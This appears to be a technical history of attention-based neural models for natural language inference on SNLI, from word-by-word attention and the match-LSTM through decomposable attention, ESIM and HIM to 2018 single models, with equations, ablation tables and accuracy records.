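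Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio developed this form of attention for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. With attention, the network takes a new weighted average of the source words for each word it writes. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the output did not get worse on sentences of 50 words or more. The weights can also cover several words at once. For example, to translate "the" in "the man" into French, the network has to use "man" as well to choose "l'" over "le" or "la".

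A sentence encoder for SNLI has the same bottleneck because it represents the whole premise with one vector. The doctoral thesis *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (Rocktäschel, 2017) questions how efficiently a single vector can represent an entire sentence. A model with attention keeps one vector per premise word and uses the hypothesis to select among them. But SNLI premises average only 14 words, so fitting a premise into one vector is probably less of a problem than in translation. Attention may help at least as much by identifying which words to compare.

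### From conditional encoding to word-by-word attention

*Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel et al., 2015) reports a score for each of three successive changes to the original SNLI LSTM.

"Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention" first chains the two sentences, a method it calls conditional encoding. One LSTM processes the premise. A second LSTM starts with the first one's final memory and processes the hypothesis, and the classifier uses only its last hidden state. The second LSTM only has to track whether each new word follows from the premise, conflicts with it or is unrelated to it, so it doesn't have to summarise the hypothesis. This model scored 80.9%, 3.3 points more than the earlier 2015 LSTM.

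Chaining may not explain much of that gain. Rocktäschel and colleagues also used different word embeddings and kept them fixed during training. They suspected that the earlier model had overfit because it adjusted its embeddings. Six months later, Bowman and colleagues' retuned LSTM scored 80.6% while encoding the sentences separately, though it had about twelve times as many parameters.

With conditional encoding, the premise still has to pass through a single memory vector. The second stage adds attention over the premise. Let y₁ to y_L be the hidden states of the first LSTM, one per premise word, and let h be the last hidden state of the second LSTM, after it has processed both sentences. The model computes

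eᵢ = w · tanh(Ayᵢ + Bh), α = softmax(e₁, …, e_L), r = Σαᵢyᵢ,

where w, A and B are parameters. It then combines r and h into one vector for the classifier. This raised accuracy to 82.3%. But the model looks back at the premise only once, at the end, and has to fit everything it needs into one average. On longer premises Rocktäschel and colleagues found that the weights were often spread almost evenly.

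In the third stage, the model looks back at every word of the hypothesis. If hₜ is the hidden state at hypothesis word t, then

eₜᵢ = w · tanh(Ayᵢ + Bhₜ + Crₜ₋₁), αₜ = softmax(eₜ₁, …, eₜL), rₜ = Σαₜᵢyᵢ + tanh(Drₜ₋₁).

Word-by-word attention gives each hypothesis word its own set of weights over the premise. The term rₜ₋₁ carries what the model attended to at the previous word into both the scores and the new average. After the last word, the classifier again gets a combination of r and h. This model scored 83.5%.

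| Model | Parameters | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional encoding, two LSTMs | 252,000 | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Conditional encoding, one larger shared LSTM | 252,000 | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Attention from the last state | 242,000 | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Attention from the last state, two-way | 242,000 | 83.0% | 82.4% |
| Word-by-word attention | 252,000 | 83.7% | 83.5% |
| Word-by-word attention, two-way | 252,000 | 83.6% | 83.2% |

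The models in the table are about equally large, which makes this comparison fairer than most from the period, but the size of the gains is uncertain. Word-by-word attention beat the better of the two models without attention by 2.1 points on the test set but only 0.7 on the development set. Rocktäschel and colleagues chose each model's settings by its development accuracy, so the development scores are all slightly inflated, and the true gain may lie between 0.7 and 2.1 points.

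The two-way versions run the same network a second time with the sentences swapped, so that it also attends over the hypothesis, and give the classifier both results. This made almost no difference. Rocktäschel and colleagues suspected that this was because entailment is asymmetric. "A man is asleep outdoors" entails "a man is asleep", but not the reverse, so a single LSTM used in both directions may get a confusing training signal. They suggested using a separate LSTM for each direction, which would double the parameters, but did not test it. The explanation is plausible, but a later model, described below, did very well while applying the same functions in both directions.

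The attention weights also partly show what the model compares. In examples from the development set, it matched "trashcan" to "garbage can", "outside" to "snow", and "boy" and "girl" to "kids". In a pair where the colour of a coat decided the label, it attended to the coat's pink but not to a toy's yellow. When the sentences had nothing in common, the weights fell on words like "the" and "a". Rocktäschel and colleagues picked these examples by hand from small random samples, and they warn against overinterpreting them. The classifier also receives h, which can carry information about both sentences, so it may not rely on the attended words.

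### The match-LSTM and its memory for mismatches

*Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM* (Wang and Jiang, 2015) identifies two problems with word-by-word attention. The model still compresses the premise into one vector, the final r, before the classifier compares it with the hypothesis. It also has no explicit way to weight some matches more than others, even though a single mismatch can determine the label.

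In their example, the premise is about a dog that jumps for a Frisbee in the snow. The hypothesis is "A cat washes his face and whiskers with his front paw". Once "cat" turns out to have no better counterpart than "dog", the pair is very likely a contradiction, whatever comes after. (This relies on SNLI's convention that both captions describe the same photo.)

The match-LSTM makes the comparison at each word and stores the result. Two ordinary LSTMs first process the sentences separately. For each hypothesis word k, attention over the premise produces a weighted average aₖ, much as before. A third LSTM, the match-LSTM itself, then takes in both aₖ and the hypothesis word's own hidden state hₖ:

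mₖ = [aₖ; hₖ], cₖ = fₖ ⊙ cₖ₋₁ + iₖ ⊙ gₖ.

The second equation is the usual LSTM memory update, with gates and new content computed from mₖ and the previous hidden state. The memory c therefore accumulates a record of how well the words have matched so far. The classifier uses only the last hidden state of this LSTM. Wang and Jiang also added a blank word, NULL, to the premise, so that a hypothesis word with no counterpart has something to align with.

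In the cat example, the attention weights align "cat" with "dog" and "washes" with "jumping", which are poor matches but the best the premise contains. "Face" and "whiskers" align with NULL. From "his" to the end of the sentence, the forget gate f stays high, which means the network keeps its memory. The mismatches found in the first three words therefore remain in memory until the classifier uses them. With the same premise and the hypothesis "An animal is outside in the cold weather, playing with a plastic toy", "animal" aligns with "dog", "toy" with "Frisbee" and "cold weather" with "snow". The values of f are much lower for this hypothesis, so these good matches fade from memory.

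Wang and Jiang concluded that the network keeps mismatches in memory, discards matches, and predicts entailment if it reaches the end without having stored an important mismatch. They checked this on the whole test set by averaging the gate values for each label. The forget gate averaged 0.446 for entailments, 0.507 for neutral pairs and 0.536 for contradictions. The order is as expected, but the standard deviations (0.12 to 0.17) are larger than the differences, so this is a tendency with many exceptions. The values of the input gate i, which lets in new content, were also as expected, averaging 0.287 for common function words and 0.347 for other words, but 0.444 for "not".

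The full model scored 86.1%. A version with vectors half as long scored 85.7%, compared with 82.6% for Wang and Jiang's own version of word-by-word attention at the same vector length. When they removed the two LSTMs that process the sentences first, attention and the match-LSTM worked directly on word embeddings. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, to 85.3%, so most of the benefit came from comparing words and little from computing what each word means in its sentence.

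The confusion matrix below counts the full model's test predictions by their true label. (The counts add up to 9,823, one short of the test set.)

| Model's label | Truly neutral | Truly entailment | Truly contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2,628 | 286 | 255 |
| Entailment | 340 | 3,005 | 159 |
| Contradiction | 250 | 77 | 2,823 |

Of the 1,367 errors, 1,131 involve the neutral label, either as the right answer or as the model's choice. The model rarely confuses entailment with contradiction, but when it does, it labels a contradiction as entailment about twice as often as the reverse. That fits Wang and Jiang's account. If entailment is the default, the model mislabels a contradiction as entailment when it misses a mismatch, while the opposite error requires it to find a mismatch that isn't there.

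### A memory slot for every word

In *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016) also applied attention inside the LSTM. Their LSTMN keeps a separate memory slot for every word it has processed. At each new word, it attends over the earlier slots and uses their weighted average in place of an ordinary LSTM's single previous memory. For pairs of sentences, they added attention over the premise in two ways. In shallow fusion, the network for the hypothesis attends to the premise at each word, as in Rocktäschel and colleagues' model. In deep fusion, a gate also writes the attended premise content into the hypothesis network's memory.

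| Numbers per vector | No cross-sentence attention | Shallow fusion | Deep fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| 300 | not reported | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| 450 | not reported | 86.0% | 86.3% |

At the smallest size, attention between the sentences added about three points with at most 70,000 extra parameters, one of the cleaner measurements of its effect. Longer vectors then added almost two more points. The best version, at 86.3%, scored slightly higher than the match-LSTM but had 3.4 million parameters, against 1.9 million. A version closer to the match-LSTM's size, with 1.7 million parameters, scored slightly lower than it. Cheng and colleagues advised caution about the record because of the difference in size. The Stanford NLP Group lists another, much smaller 2016 model that compares the sentences and scored 85.1% with 190,000 parameters.

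### Decomposable attention

Wang and Jiang had shown that a model could do well without its sentence-processing LSTMs. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues removed recurrent networks altogether in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). In one of their examples, thunder and lightning outside Bob's room keep him from sleeping. The premise is long and hard to summarise, but a reader can tell that Bob is awake by matching "cannot sleep" to "awake", and that "It is sunny outside" is false by matching "sunny" to "thunder and lightning". Their model does only this kind of matching, in three steps.

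Let a₁, a₂, … be the embeddings of the premise words and b₁, b₂, … those of the hypothesis words. F, G and H are small feed-forward neural networks.

1. Attend. Score every premise word against every hypothesis word with eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ). For each premise word i, a softmax over the hypothesis words turns its scores into weights, and b̂ᵢ is the weighted average of the hypothesis embeddings. For each hypothesis word j, a softmax over the premise words gives the average âⱼ in the same way.
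2. Compare. Compute v₁ᵢ = G([aᵢ; b̂ᵢ]) for each premise word and v₂ⱼ = G([bⱼ; âⱼ]) for each hypothesis word.
3. Aggregate. Add up the results for each sentence, v₁ = Σv₁ᵢ and v₂ = Σv₂ⱼ, and let H([v₁; v₂]) give one score per label.

Applying F to each word separately reduces computation. A pair of typical length, with 14 and 8 words, needs 22 runs of F, while a network that took one word from each sentence as input would need 112. The model can also process all the words at once, whereas an LSTM processes them one after another.

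A tiny case with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. Take the premise "dogs sleep" and the hypothesis "animals run". Let the embeddings have two entries, one for what kind of creature a word names and one for activity, with rest positive and motion negative:

dogs = (1, 0), sleep = (0, 1), animals = (0.5, 0), run = (0, −1).

Suppose training has produced an F that sorts words by type, so that "dogs" and "animals" become (2, 0), while "sleep" and "run" become (0, 2). The score for "dogs" with "animals" is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4, and for "dogs" with "run" it is 0. A softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.98 on "animals" and 0.02 on "run". For "sleep", the weights are 0.02 on "animals" and 0.98 on "run". F has to be a separate function because "sleep" and "run" must align even though their embeddings point in opposite directions.

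Let G be simply the size of the difference in each entry. The attend and compare steps then give:

| Word | Weighted average from the other sentence | Result of G |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0.49, −0.02) | (0.51, 0.02) |
| sleep | (0.01, −0.98) | (0.01, 1.98) |
| animals | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.48, 0.02) |
| run | (0.02, 0.98) | (0.02, 1.98) |

The sums are v₁ = (0.52, 2.00) and v₂ = (0.50, 2.00). In this example, H scores contradiction by adding the two activity entries, which gives 4.00, and always scores entailment 2 and neutral 1. A final softmax gives contradiction a probability of 84%. If the hypothesis is "animals sleep" instead, the activity entries shrink to 0.04 each, and entailment becomes the most likely label at 66%. In the real model, F, G and H each have two layers of 200 units and are trained jointly. A trained G can also use the direction of a difference, which this toy version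 discards. The model needs that direction to capture the fact that dogs are animals but animals need not be dogs.

The model scored 86.3%, level with the best LSTMN, with 382,000 parameters. It needed long training, and Parikh and colleagues ran 50 million steps of four pairs each, or about 360 passes through the training set. *Natural Language Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, trains a version with smaller word embeddings for four passes and gets 82.8%.

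A second version adds attention within each sentence, an idea Parikh and colleagues took from the LSTMN. Before the attend step, the model combines each word's embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings in the same sentence. The weight between two words depends on a similarity score plus a learned number for the distance and direction between them, with one shared value for all distances above ten words. This learned number is the model's only information about word order. The second version raised accuracy to 86.8%, with 582,000 parameters.

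ESIM, the model in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), reuses the alignment step. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of Parikh's co-authors, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention within a sequence. This led to the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

### How much word order matters on SNLI

Parikh and colleagues concluded that, at least for this task, comparing pairs of words matters more than representing whole sentences. The scores of different types of model support this:

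| | Ignores word order | Processes words in order |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes each sentence separately | 80.6% (sum of embeddings) | 81.5% (BiLSTM), 84.2% (BiLSTM with inner attention) |
| Aligns words across sentences | 86.3% (decomposable attention) | 86.1% (match-LSTM), 86.3% (LSTMN) |

The sum of embeddings and the first BiLSTM come from the same experiments, so the difference between them suggests that word order added about one point. Alignment without word order added almost six points. The other figures come from groups that tuned their models differently. Compared with the best sentence encoder of the time, the advantage of alignment shrinks to about two points, which is still more than these models gained from word order once they had alignment.

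The version without intra-sentence attention adds up its comparisons, so, as with a plain sum of word embeddings, two hypotheses with the same words in a different order always get identical scores, regardless of training. It could not have reached 86.3% if many test pairs required the model to use word order. Such pairs seem to be rare, most likely because workers wrote new captions and had little reason to reorder the words of the old one.

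Parikh and colleagues give two examples that do need word order. In the first, the premise is "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain" and the hypothesis is "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog". Both versions of their model labeled this an entailment, while the match-LSTM and SPINN, the tree-based sentence encoder, correctly labeled it a contradiction. In the second, the premise is "A band playing with fans watching" and the hypothesis is "A band watches the fans play". All four models, including the two that process words in order, wrongly labeled this an entailment.

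A model that has access to word order may not use it well, and the access may even make its answers worse. In one example, people are sitting on the edge of a fountain, and the hypothesis is that the fountain is splashing them. Both versions of decomposable attention chose the correct label, neutral, while the match-LSTM and SPINN chose contradiction. Parikh and colleagues thought these last two models might have erred because "fountain" is the subject of one sentence but not the other. They selected their examples to illustrate wins and losses, so the examples can't show how often each occurs.

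The paper's conclusion holds for SNLI, where a model can label most pairs without working out who did what to whom. The qualification "at least for this task" is important because language understanding in general may require more. Decomposable attention would have scored much lower on a corpus with more pairs like the horses and the carriage.

### Accuracy by label

Parikh and colleagues also broke down the development accuracy of four models by the true label:

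| Model | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN | 80.6% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| Match-LSTM | 81.6% | 91.6% | 87.4% |
| Decomposable attention | 83.6% | 91.3% | 85.8% |
| Decomposable attention with intra-sentence attention | 83.7% | 92.1% | 86.7% |

Neutral pairs are the hardest for every model. Like an entailed hypothesis, a neutral one often shares most of its content with the premise, but it adds a detail that can't be determined from the premise. If the premise describes two kids hugging in the ocean, the hypothesis "Two kids enjoy their day at the beach" is neutral because they may not be enjoying themselves. SPINN and the match-LSTM labeled this pair an entailment. Decomposable attention classified it correctly, and neutral pairs account for most of its gains. Without intra-sentence attention, it did 2.0 points better than the match-LSTM on neutral pairs but 1.6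 points worse on contradictions.

The annotators also agreed least on neutral, so some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels. Doubtful labels can't explain the whole pattern, though, because annotators agreed more on contradictions than on entailments, and all four models did worse on contradictions. In many of the pairs that every model got wrong, the label depends on a single word. All four predicted entailment for a pair in which a woman closes her eyes to play the cello in the premise and has them open in the hypothesis, and for another in which two women at a bar become three. Word embeddings are one likely reason, since "open" and "closed", or "two" and "three", appear in similar contexts and so get similar vectors. Parikh and colleagues suspected the same problem with "play" and "watch" in a pair where dogs play with a tennis ball in the premise and watch a tennis match in the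 hypothesis. Their basic model labeled that pair neutral, while the version with intra-sentence attention correctly labeled it a contradiction.

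## Reaching 88% in the second half of 2016

In June 2016 decomposable attention had the highest accuracy, 86.8%, although it used almost no information about word order. The models that surpassed it kept its alignment of words across the two sentences and again used LSTMs, trees or both. By late September the highest accuracy was 88.3%. ESIM, the best single model of the year, consists mostly of parts introduced in earlier SNLI papers, and no one part accounts for more than about two points of its accuracy.

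### Trees with attention

Munkhdalai and Yu set the next record, 87.3%, in July 2016 by adding cross-sentence attention to their neural tree indexers, which build trees without a parser. A tree over n words has 2n − 1 nodes with a vector each, so attention over the tree can pick out single words, short phrases or larger pieces. They did this in stages:

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attention between the sentences | 83.4% |
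| Every node of the hypothesis attends to the premise tree | 85.9% |
| An extra LSTM collects the results of this attention | 87.1% |
| The same in both directions | 87.3% |

The extra LSTM follows the idea of Wang and Jiang's match-LSTM, which had scored 86.1% without trees. The most similar version here scored 87.1%, so trees may add about one percentage point, though the two groups also used different classifiers and settings.

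How the tree groups its nodes seems to have mattered little for attention. Munkhdalai and Yu also tried a form of attention that combines each node's vector only with those of its two children and passes the result up the tree. It scored 86.4%, against 87.1% for attention that treats all the nodes as one list.

Paria, Annervaz and colleagues (2016), in *A Neural Architecture Mimicking Humans End-to-End for Natural Language Inference*, built a similar tree in November and scored 87.6%. They wanted the model to compare different pairs of phrases in different ways. Suppose the premise is "The couple is walking on the sea shore" and the hypothesis is "The man and woman are wide awake". A reader has to check that "the couple" and "the man and woman" are the same people, but that "walking" implies "wide awake". The model therefore has 11 small networks, called operators, and a softmax that sets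 how much each one contributes:

g = softmax(W[t; h]), O = Σgₖ · operatorₖ([t; h]).

Here h is the vector for one piece of the hypothesis, t is the attention-weighted average of the premise pieces aligned with it, and W is a parameter matrix. An LSTM then combines the outputs O for all the pieces. Their results include no version with a single operator, so it is unclear whether the operators helped.

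With a BiLSTM in place of the tree, the model scored 86.4%, 1.2 points less, despite having 6 million parameters instead of 2 million. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the tree, because the BiLSTM version also passed the original word embeddings to the attention step. Neutral pairs were still the hardest for the tree version, at 84.8%, compared with 93.2% for entailments.

### The re-read LSTM

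Some hypotheses have no obvious words to align. "These girls are having a great time looking for seashells" entails "The girls are outside", but nothing in the premise matches "outside". Sha, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Reading and Thinking*, tried to handle such cases by putting attention inside the LSTM that processes the hypothesis. At each word, their re-read LSTM takes a weighted average m of the premise words and adds it to the hidden state:

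hₜ = oₜ ⊙ (tanh(cₜ) + tanh(mₜ)).

The vector o is the LSTM's output gate, and c is its memory of the hypothesis. This memory also helps set the attention weights over the premise at the next step, so those weights depend on the hypothesis so far. In the example, they move towards words like "seashells" after the model processes "outside". The model scored 87.5% on SNLI.

When Sha and colleagues stopped the memory c from affecting the weights, accuracy fell to 84.8%, about the same as the best sentence encoder of the time. One would expect this, since the weights then depended on the premise alone.

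In another of their tests, taking m out of the hidden state lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 87.3%. This is puzzling because m is the only route from the premise to the classifier in the published equations, and a model without access to the premise could hardly do so well. The network they ran presumably had another connection between the sentences, which makes it hard to tell how much the re-reading itself contributed.

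### ESIM step by step

In *Enhancing and Combining Sequential and Tree LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), Chen, Ling and colleagues thought that researchers had moved on to complicated networks before getting the most out of ordinary LSTMs. Their Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) follows the overall plan of decomposable attention. Let a₁, a₂, … be the embeddings of the premise words and b₁, b₂, … those of the hypothesis words.

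1. Encode. A BiLSTM processes each sentence and produces one vector per word, āᵢ = BiLSTM(a, i) and b̄ⱼ = BiLSTM(b, j). Each vector has 600 numbers, 300 from each direction.
2. Align. The model scores every premise word against every hypothesis word with eᵢⱼ = āᵢ · b̄ⱼ. It then takes weighted averages as decomposable attention does, so that each premise word i gets an average ãᵢ of the vectors b̄ⱼ, and each hypothesis word j gets an average b̃ⱼ of the vectors āᵢ.
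3. Compare. For each premise word the model forms mᵢ = [āᵢ; ãᵢ; āᵢ − ãᵢ; āᵢ ⊙ ãᵢ], and it does the same for each hypothesis word with b̄ⱼ and b̃ⱼ.
4. Compose. A one-layer network F shortens each of these long vectors. A second BiLSTM then processes them in order, so that vᵢ = BiLSTM(F(m), i).
5. Pool. For each sentence, the model takes both the average and the largest value of every entry across the words. It joins the four results into v = [v_a,ave; v_a,max; v_b,ave; v_b,max].
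6. Classify. A network with one hidden layer turns v into three scores, and a softmax turns those into probabilities.

Decomposable attention aligns bare word embeddings, so "pink" has the same vector whether it describes a coat or a toy. In ESIM, the vector can also reflect the noun, because the BiLSTM processes the whole sentence before alignment. The comparison in step 3 has the same four parts as Mou and colleagues' matching vector, but applies them to a word and its aligned counterpart instead of two whole sentences.

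The second BiLSTM replaces decomposable attention's comparison network G, which treats each word separately. The BiLSTM lets the model use neighbouring comparisons when it assesses how well a word matches. Lan and Xu also describe ESIM as a close relative of decomposable attention, but they say a tree-LSTM replaces G. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the tree-LSTM belongs to a separate model that they later combine with ESIM.

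Pooling replaces a sum, which grows with the length of the sentence. Suppose that one entry of v measures mismatch. In an eight-word hypothesis, seven words have a value of 0 and one has 0.9. In a sixteen-word hypothesis, every word has 0.1. The sums are 0.9 and 1.6, so the second hypothesis appears to be the worse match, although it contains no real conflict. The averages are about equal, at 0.11 and 0.10, while the largest values, 0.9 and 0.1, pick out the one clear mismatch. (The numbers are made up.)

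ESIM has 4.3 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, and labelled 92.6% of its training pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues started from GloVe embeddings and adjusted them during training. They used dropout to limit memorisation, which zeroes a random half of each layer's inputs at every training step.

They also tried a more complicated scoring function for alignment, the extra network that decomposable attention applies to each word before scoring, and more layers in the comparison step. None of these improved accuracy on the development pairs. Attention within each sentence, which had given decomposable attention half a point, added nothing once the model had a BiLSTM. GRUs did worse than LSTMs.

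### What each part of ESIM contributes

Chen and colleagues then took parts away. The version of their paper from April 2017, *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, gives the accuracy after single changes to the model, which by then scored 88.0%:

| Single change to ESIM | Test accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | |
| Sums in place of average and max pooling | 87.1% | 0.9 |
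| No difference and product in the comparison | 87.0% | 1.0 |
| No encoding BiLSTM | 86.3% | 1.7 |

Any one of these changes would have put ESIM behind the neural tree indexers, which scored 87.3%. Pooling and the extra comparison terms are minor design choices that need little computation, yet each raised accuracy as much as a new type of network did in 2016.

The three losses sum to 3.6 points, but this sum doesn't measure the parts' combined contribution. An earlier revision of the paper makes the changes cumulatively. In the last two rows, a feed-forward network, which handles each word separately, replaces the BiLSTM.

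| Changes so far | Test accuracy | Further loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | |
| Sums in place of pooling | 87.1% | 0.9 |
| Also no difference and product | 86.8% | 0.3 |
| Also no second BiLSTM | 86.1% | 0.7 |
| Also no encoding BiLSTM | 84.0% | 2.1 |

Removing the difference and product lowers accuracy by 1.0 points, but by only 0.3 if the pooling has already been removed. The model gets about 88 fewer test pairs right without pooling, about 98 fewer without the difference and product, and about 118 fewer without both, well below the sum of 186. Some pairs probably need both parts, and if the model already gets these wrong without pooling, removing the difference and product can't add to the errors on them. These are net counts, since a changed model usually gets some pairs right that the original got wrong.

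Removing a part can also lower accuracy more when other parts are already missing. Removing the encoding BiLSTM lowers accuracy by 1.7 points from the full model and by 2.1 points as the last step of the series, probably because the two BiLSTMs partly do the same job. If only the first is removed, the second still processes the comparisons in order, but without either, the model has no information about word order.

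Chen and colleagues' fully reduced model is similar to decomposable attention, but it scored 84.0%, below the 86.3% reported by Parikh and colleagues, who may have tuned this simple design better or trained it for longer. Some details of the models also differ. ESIM improves on the reduced model by 4.0 points and on decomposable attention's published score by 1.7.

A model from another group fits the idea that small components together improve accuracy. Like ESIM, the BiLSTM version of Paria and colleagues' model aligns BiLSTM vectors across the sentences, but only from the hypothesis to the premise. It has no difference or product terms and takes its final vector from an LSTM without pooling. It scored 86.4%, 1.6 points below ESIM.

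### HIM and the value of parse trees

The Hybrid Inference Model (HIM) combines ESIM with a second network that has the same plan but uses tree-LSTMs where ESIM has BiLSTMs. The trees are grammatical ones from the Stanford Parser, which come with the corpus. A tree-LSTM works much like the REDUCE step in SPINN and computes each node's vector from those of its two children:

hₜ = TreeLSTM(xₜ, h_left, h_right).

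In the encoding step, the input x is a word embedding at the leaves and a fixed placeholder at all other nodes. Every node of one tree then attends to every node of the other, which lets the model align words, phrases and clauses. For a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8, the trees have 27 and 15 nodes, which makes 405 alignment scores, compared with 112 in ESIM. In the composition step, a second tree-LSTM takes each node's comparison vector as its input x and works up to the root. The classifier receives the pooled vectors and the two root vectors.

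HIM averages the probabilities from ESIM and the tree model. For example, if ESIM assigns 0.55 to neutral and 0.45 to contradiction, and the tree model assigns them 0.20 and 0.80, the averages are 0.375 and 0.625, so HIM predicts contradiction. HIM has 7.7 million parameters and scored 88.6%, which is 0.6 points higher than ESIM alone, or about 59 more test pairs classified correctly.

Chen and colleagues examined a contradiction in which the premise describes someone reading and standing, and the hypothesis includes "sitting down". ESIM aligned "sitting" equally with "reading" and "standing", and neither "sitting" nor "down" much affected its prediction. The tree model aligned two nodes of the hypothesis with one node of the premise, gave those two nodes high weight, and predicted the right label.

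Averaging two different models often raises accuracy even if neither is better than the other, because they make different mistakes. HIM's lead over ESIM is therefore weak evidence that grammar helps. Chen and colleagues ran a better test by averaging ESIM with a model that uses plain binary trees, which join neighbouring words in pairs as the neural tree indexers do. This average scored 88.2%. By this comparison, 0.2 points of HIM's gain came from adding any tree model and 0.4 from the grammatical structure. Chen and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but 0.4 points is only about 39 pairs. They did not report the average of two separately trained ESIMs, which would show how much averaging adds without trees.

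### The dates of the records

Different sources give different scores for ESIM and HIM because Chen and colleagues revised their paper. The first version, from 20 September 2016, gives 87.7% for the sequential model, then called EBIM, and 88.3% for its average with the parse-tree model. A revision under the same title raised these to 88.0% and 88.6%. It cites papers from December 2016, so it dates from that month or later. The renamed version of April 2017 has the same two scores. The Stanford NLP Group lists 88.6% as a 2016 result, but only the 87.7% and 88.3% scores certainly date from that year.

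The LSTMN has a similar history. The first version of Cheng and colleagues' paper, in January 2016, reported a best score of 84.9%, below the match-LSTM. Later tables give the model 86.3%, which would have been a record that January. The higher score had appeared by mid-July, when Munkhdalai and Yu included it in their table. If it appeared before the decomposable attention model did in June, it was briefly the record, by 0.2 points.

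With each score dated to the version that first reported it, the main records are:

| Month | Model | Test accuracy | Gain in points | Gain in test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2015 | Feature-based classifier | 78.2% | | |
| Sep 2015 | Word-by-word attention | 83.5% | 5.3 | 521 |
| Dec 2015 | Match-LSTM | 86.1% | 2.6 | 255 |
| Jun 2016 | Decomposable attention with intra-sentence attention | 86.8% | 0.7 | 69 |
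| Jul 2016 | Neural tree indexers | 87.3% | 0.5 | 49 |
| Sep 2016 | HIM, first version | 88.3% | 1.0 | 98 |
| Later revision | HIM | 88.6% | 0.3 | 29 |

The published scores are rounded to a tenth of a point, so each count of pairs could be off by about ten. The binary-tree LSTM and the re-read LSTM do not appear because both came after HIM's first version. Paria et al. and Sha et al. each presented their result as the best so far, but neither paper's results table includes HIM.

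The record rose by 10.1 points up to September 2016, or 10.4 counting the later revision. The first 7.9 points came in the first four months, from Rocktäschel and colleagues in September 2015 and Wang and Jiang on 30 December. The next 2.2 points took almost nine months, so the pace fell from nearly two points a month to about a quarter of a point.

Progress slowed even after allowing for the fact that a model with fewer errors has less room to improve. The error rate fell from 21.8% to 13.9% in the first four months, a reduction of 36%. By September 2016 it was 11.7%, a further reduction of only 16% in twice the time. The revised HIM brought it to 11.4%.

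The early gains were also large partly because the starting point was low. The retested sum of word embeddings reached 80.6%, 2.4 points above the first record. If the baselines had been that strong in August 2015, the gain over the first four months would have been about 5.5 points. The last record of 2016 also overstates the pace of progress, because HIM averages two models. The best single-model accuracy rose only from 87.3% in July to 87.7% in September, about 39 more correct answers.

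## Small gains near 88%, 2017 to mid-2018

Between early 2017 and mid-2018, the best single-model accuracy on SNLI rose from 88.0% to 88.9%, a gain of about 88 of the 9,824 test pairs. This single-model comparison excludes models with large-scale pretraining, one of which reached 89.9% in 2018. Ensembles, which combine several trained models, reached 90.1%. Most of the differences between the single models are too small to show that one design is better than another, because the test set can't measure them reliably and retraining the same design can change its score by just as much.

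### The single models

The Stanford NLP Group lists these results for the main models of the period:

| Model | Year | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, single | Test accuracy, ensemble | Gain from ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMPM | 2017 | 90.9% | 87.5% | 88.8% | 1.3 |
| DIIN | 2017 | 91.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 0.9 |
| Multiway Attention Network | 2018 | 94.5% | 88.3% | 89.4% | 1.1 |
| Stochastic Answer Network | 2018 | 93.3% | 88.5% | not listed | |
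| DR-BiLSTM | 2018 | 94.1% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 0.8 |
| CAFE | 2018 | 89.8% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 0.8 |
| KIM | 2017 | 94.1% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 0.5 |
| DMAN | 2018 | 95.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 0.8 |
| DRCN | 2018 | 93.1% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 1.2 |

All of them compare the two sentences directly, as ESIM does. Their training accuracies differ by more than five points, but higher training accuracy did little to raise test accuracy. CAFE and DR-BiLSTM tie on the test set, although DR-BiLSTM's training accuracy is 4.3 points higher.

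The designs themselves vary a good deal. Gong, Luo and Zhang (2017), in *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space*, dropped LSTMs and used a network made for recognising images. ESIM scores a premise word against a hypothesis word by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives one number. The Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) skips the addition and keeps the whole vector of products:

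Iᵢⱼ = pᵢ ⊙ hⱼ.

Each vector has 448 entries, so a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8 produce 50,176 numbers, compared with 112 in ESIM. The result is shaped like an image, with one pixel for each pair of words and 448 colour channels. A convolutional network then extracts patterns from it. Despite its very different design, the model scored 88.0%, the same as ESIM.

*DR-BiLSTM* (Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues, 2018) is much closer to ESIM. It adds Rocktäschel and colleagues' conditional encoding, in which the LSTM for one sentence starts from the final state of the LSTM for the other. It applies this encoding in both directions, before and after the alignment step. Without the encoding, accuracy on the development pairs fell from 88.69% to 88.20%, a difference of about 48 pairs.

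Correcting spelling mistakes helped almost as much. Some words in the development and test pairs never occur in the training data because the writer misspelled them, and Ghaeini and colleagues ran those through Microsoft's spell-checker. It corrected "daschunds" to "dachshunds", but it also changed "kiled" to "killed" in "Two kiled men hold bagpipes", where the writer surely meant "kilted". These corrections, along with a few simple rules for capitals, hyphens and prefixes, raised the single model's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.9%. The Stanford NLP Group now offers a spell-checked test set but doesn't list scores on it, because those scores are not comparable with the others.

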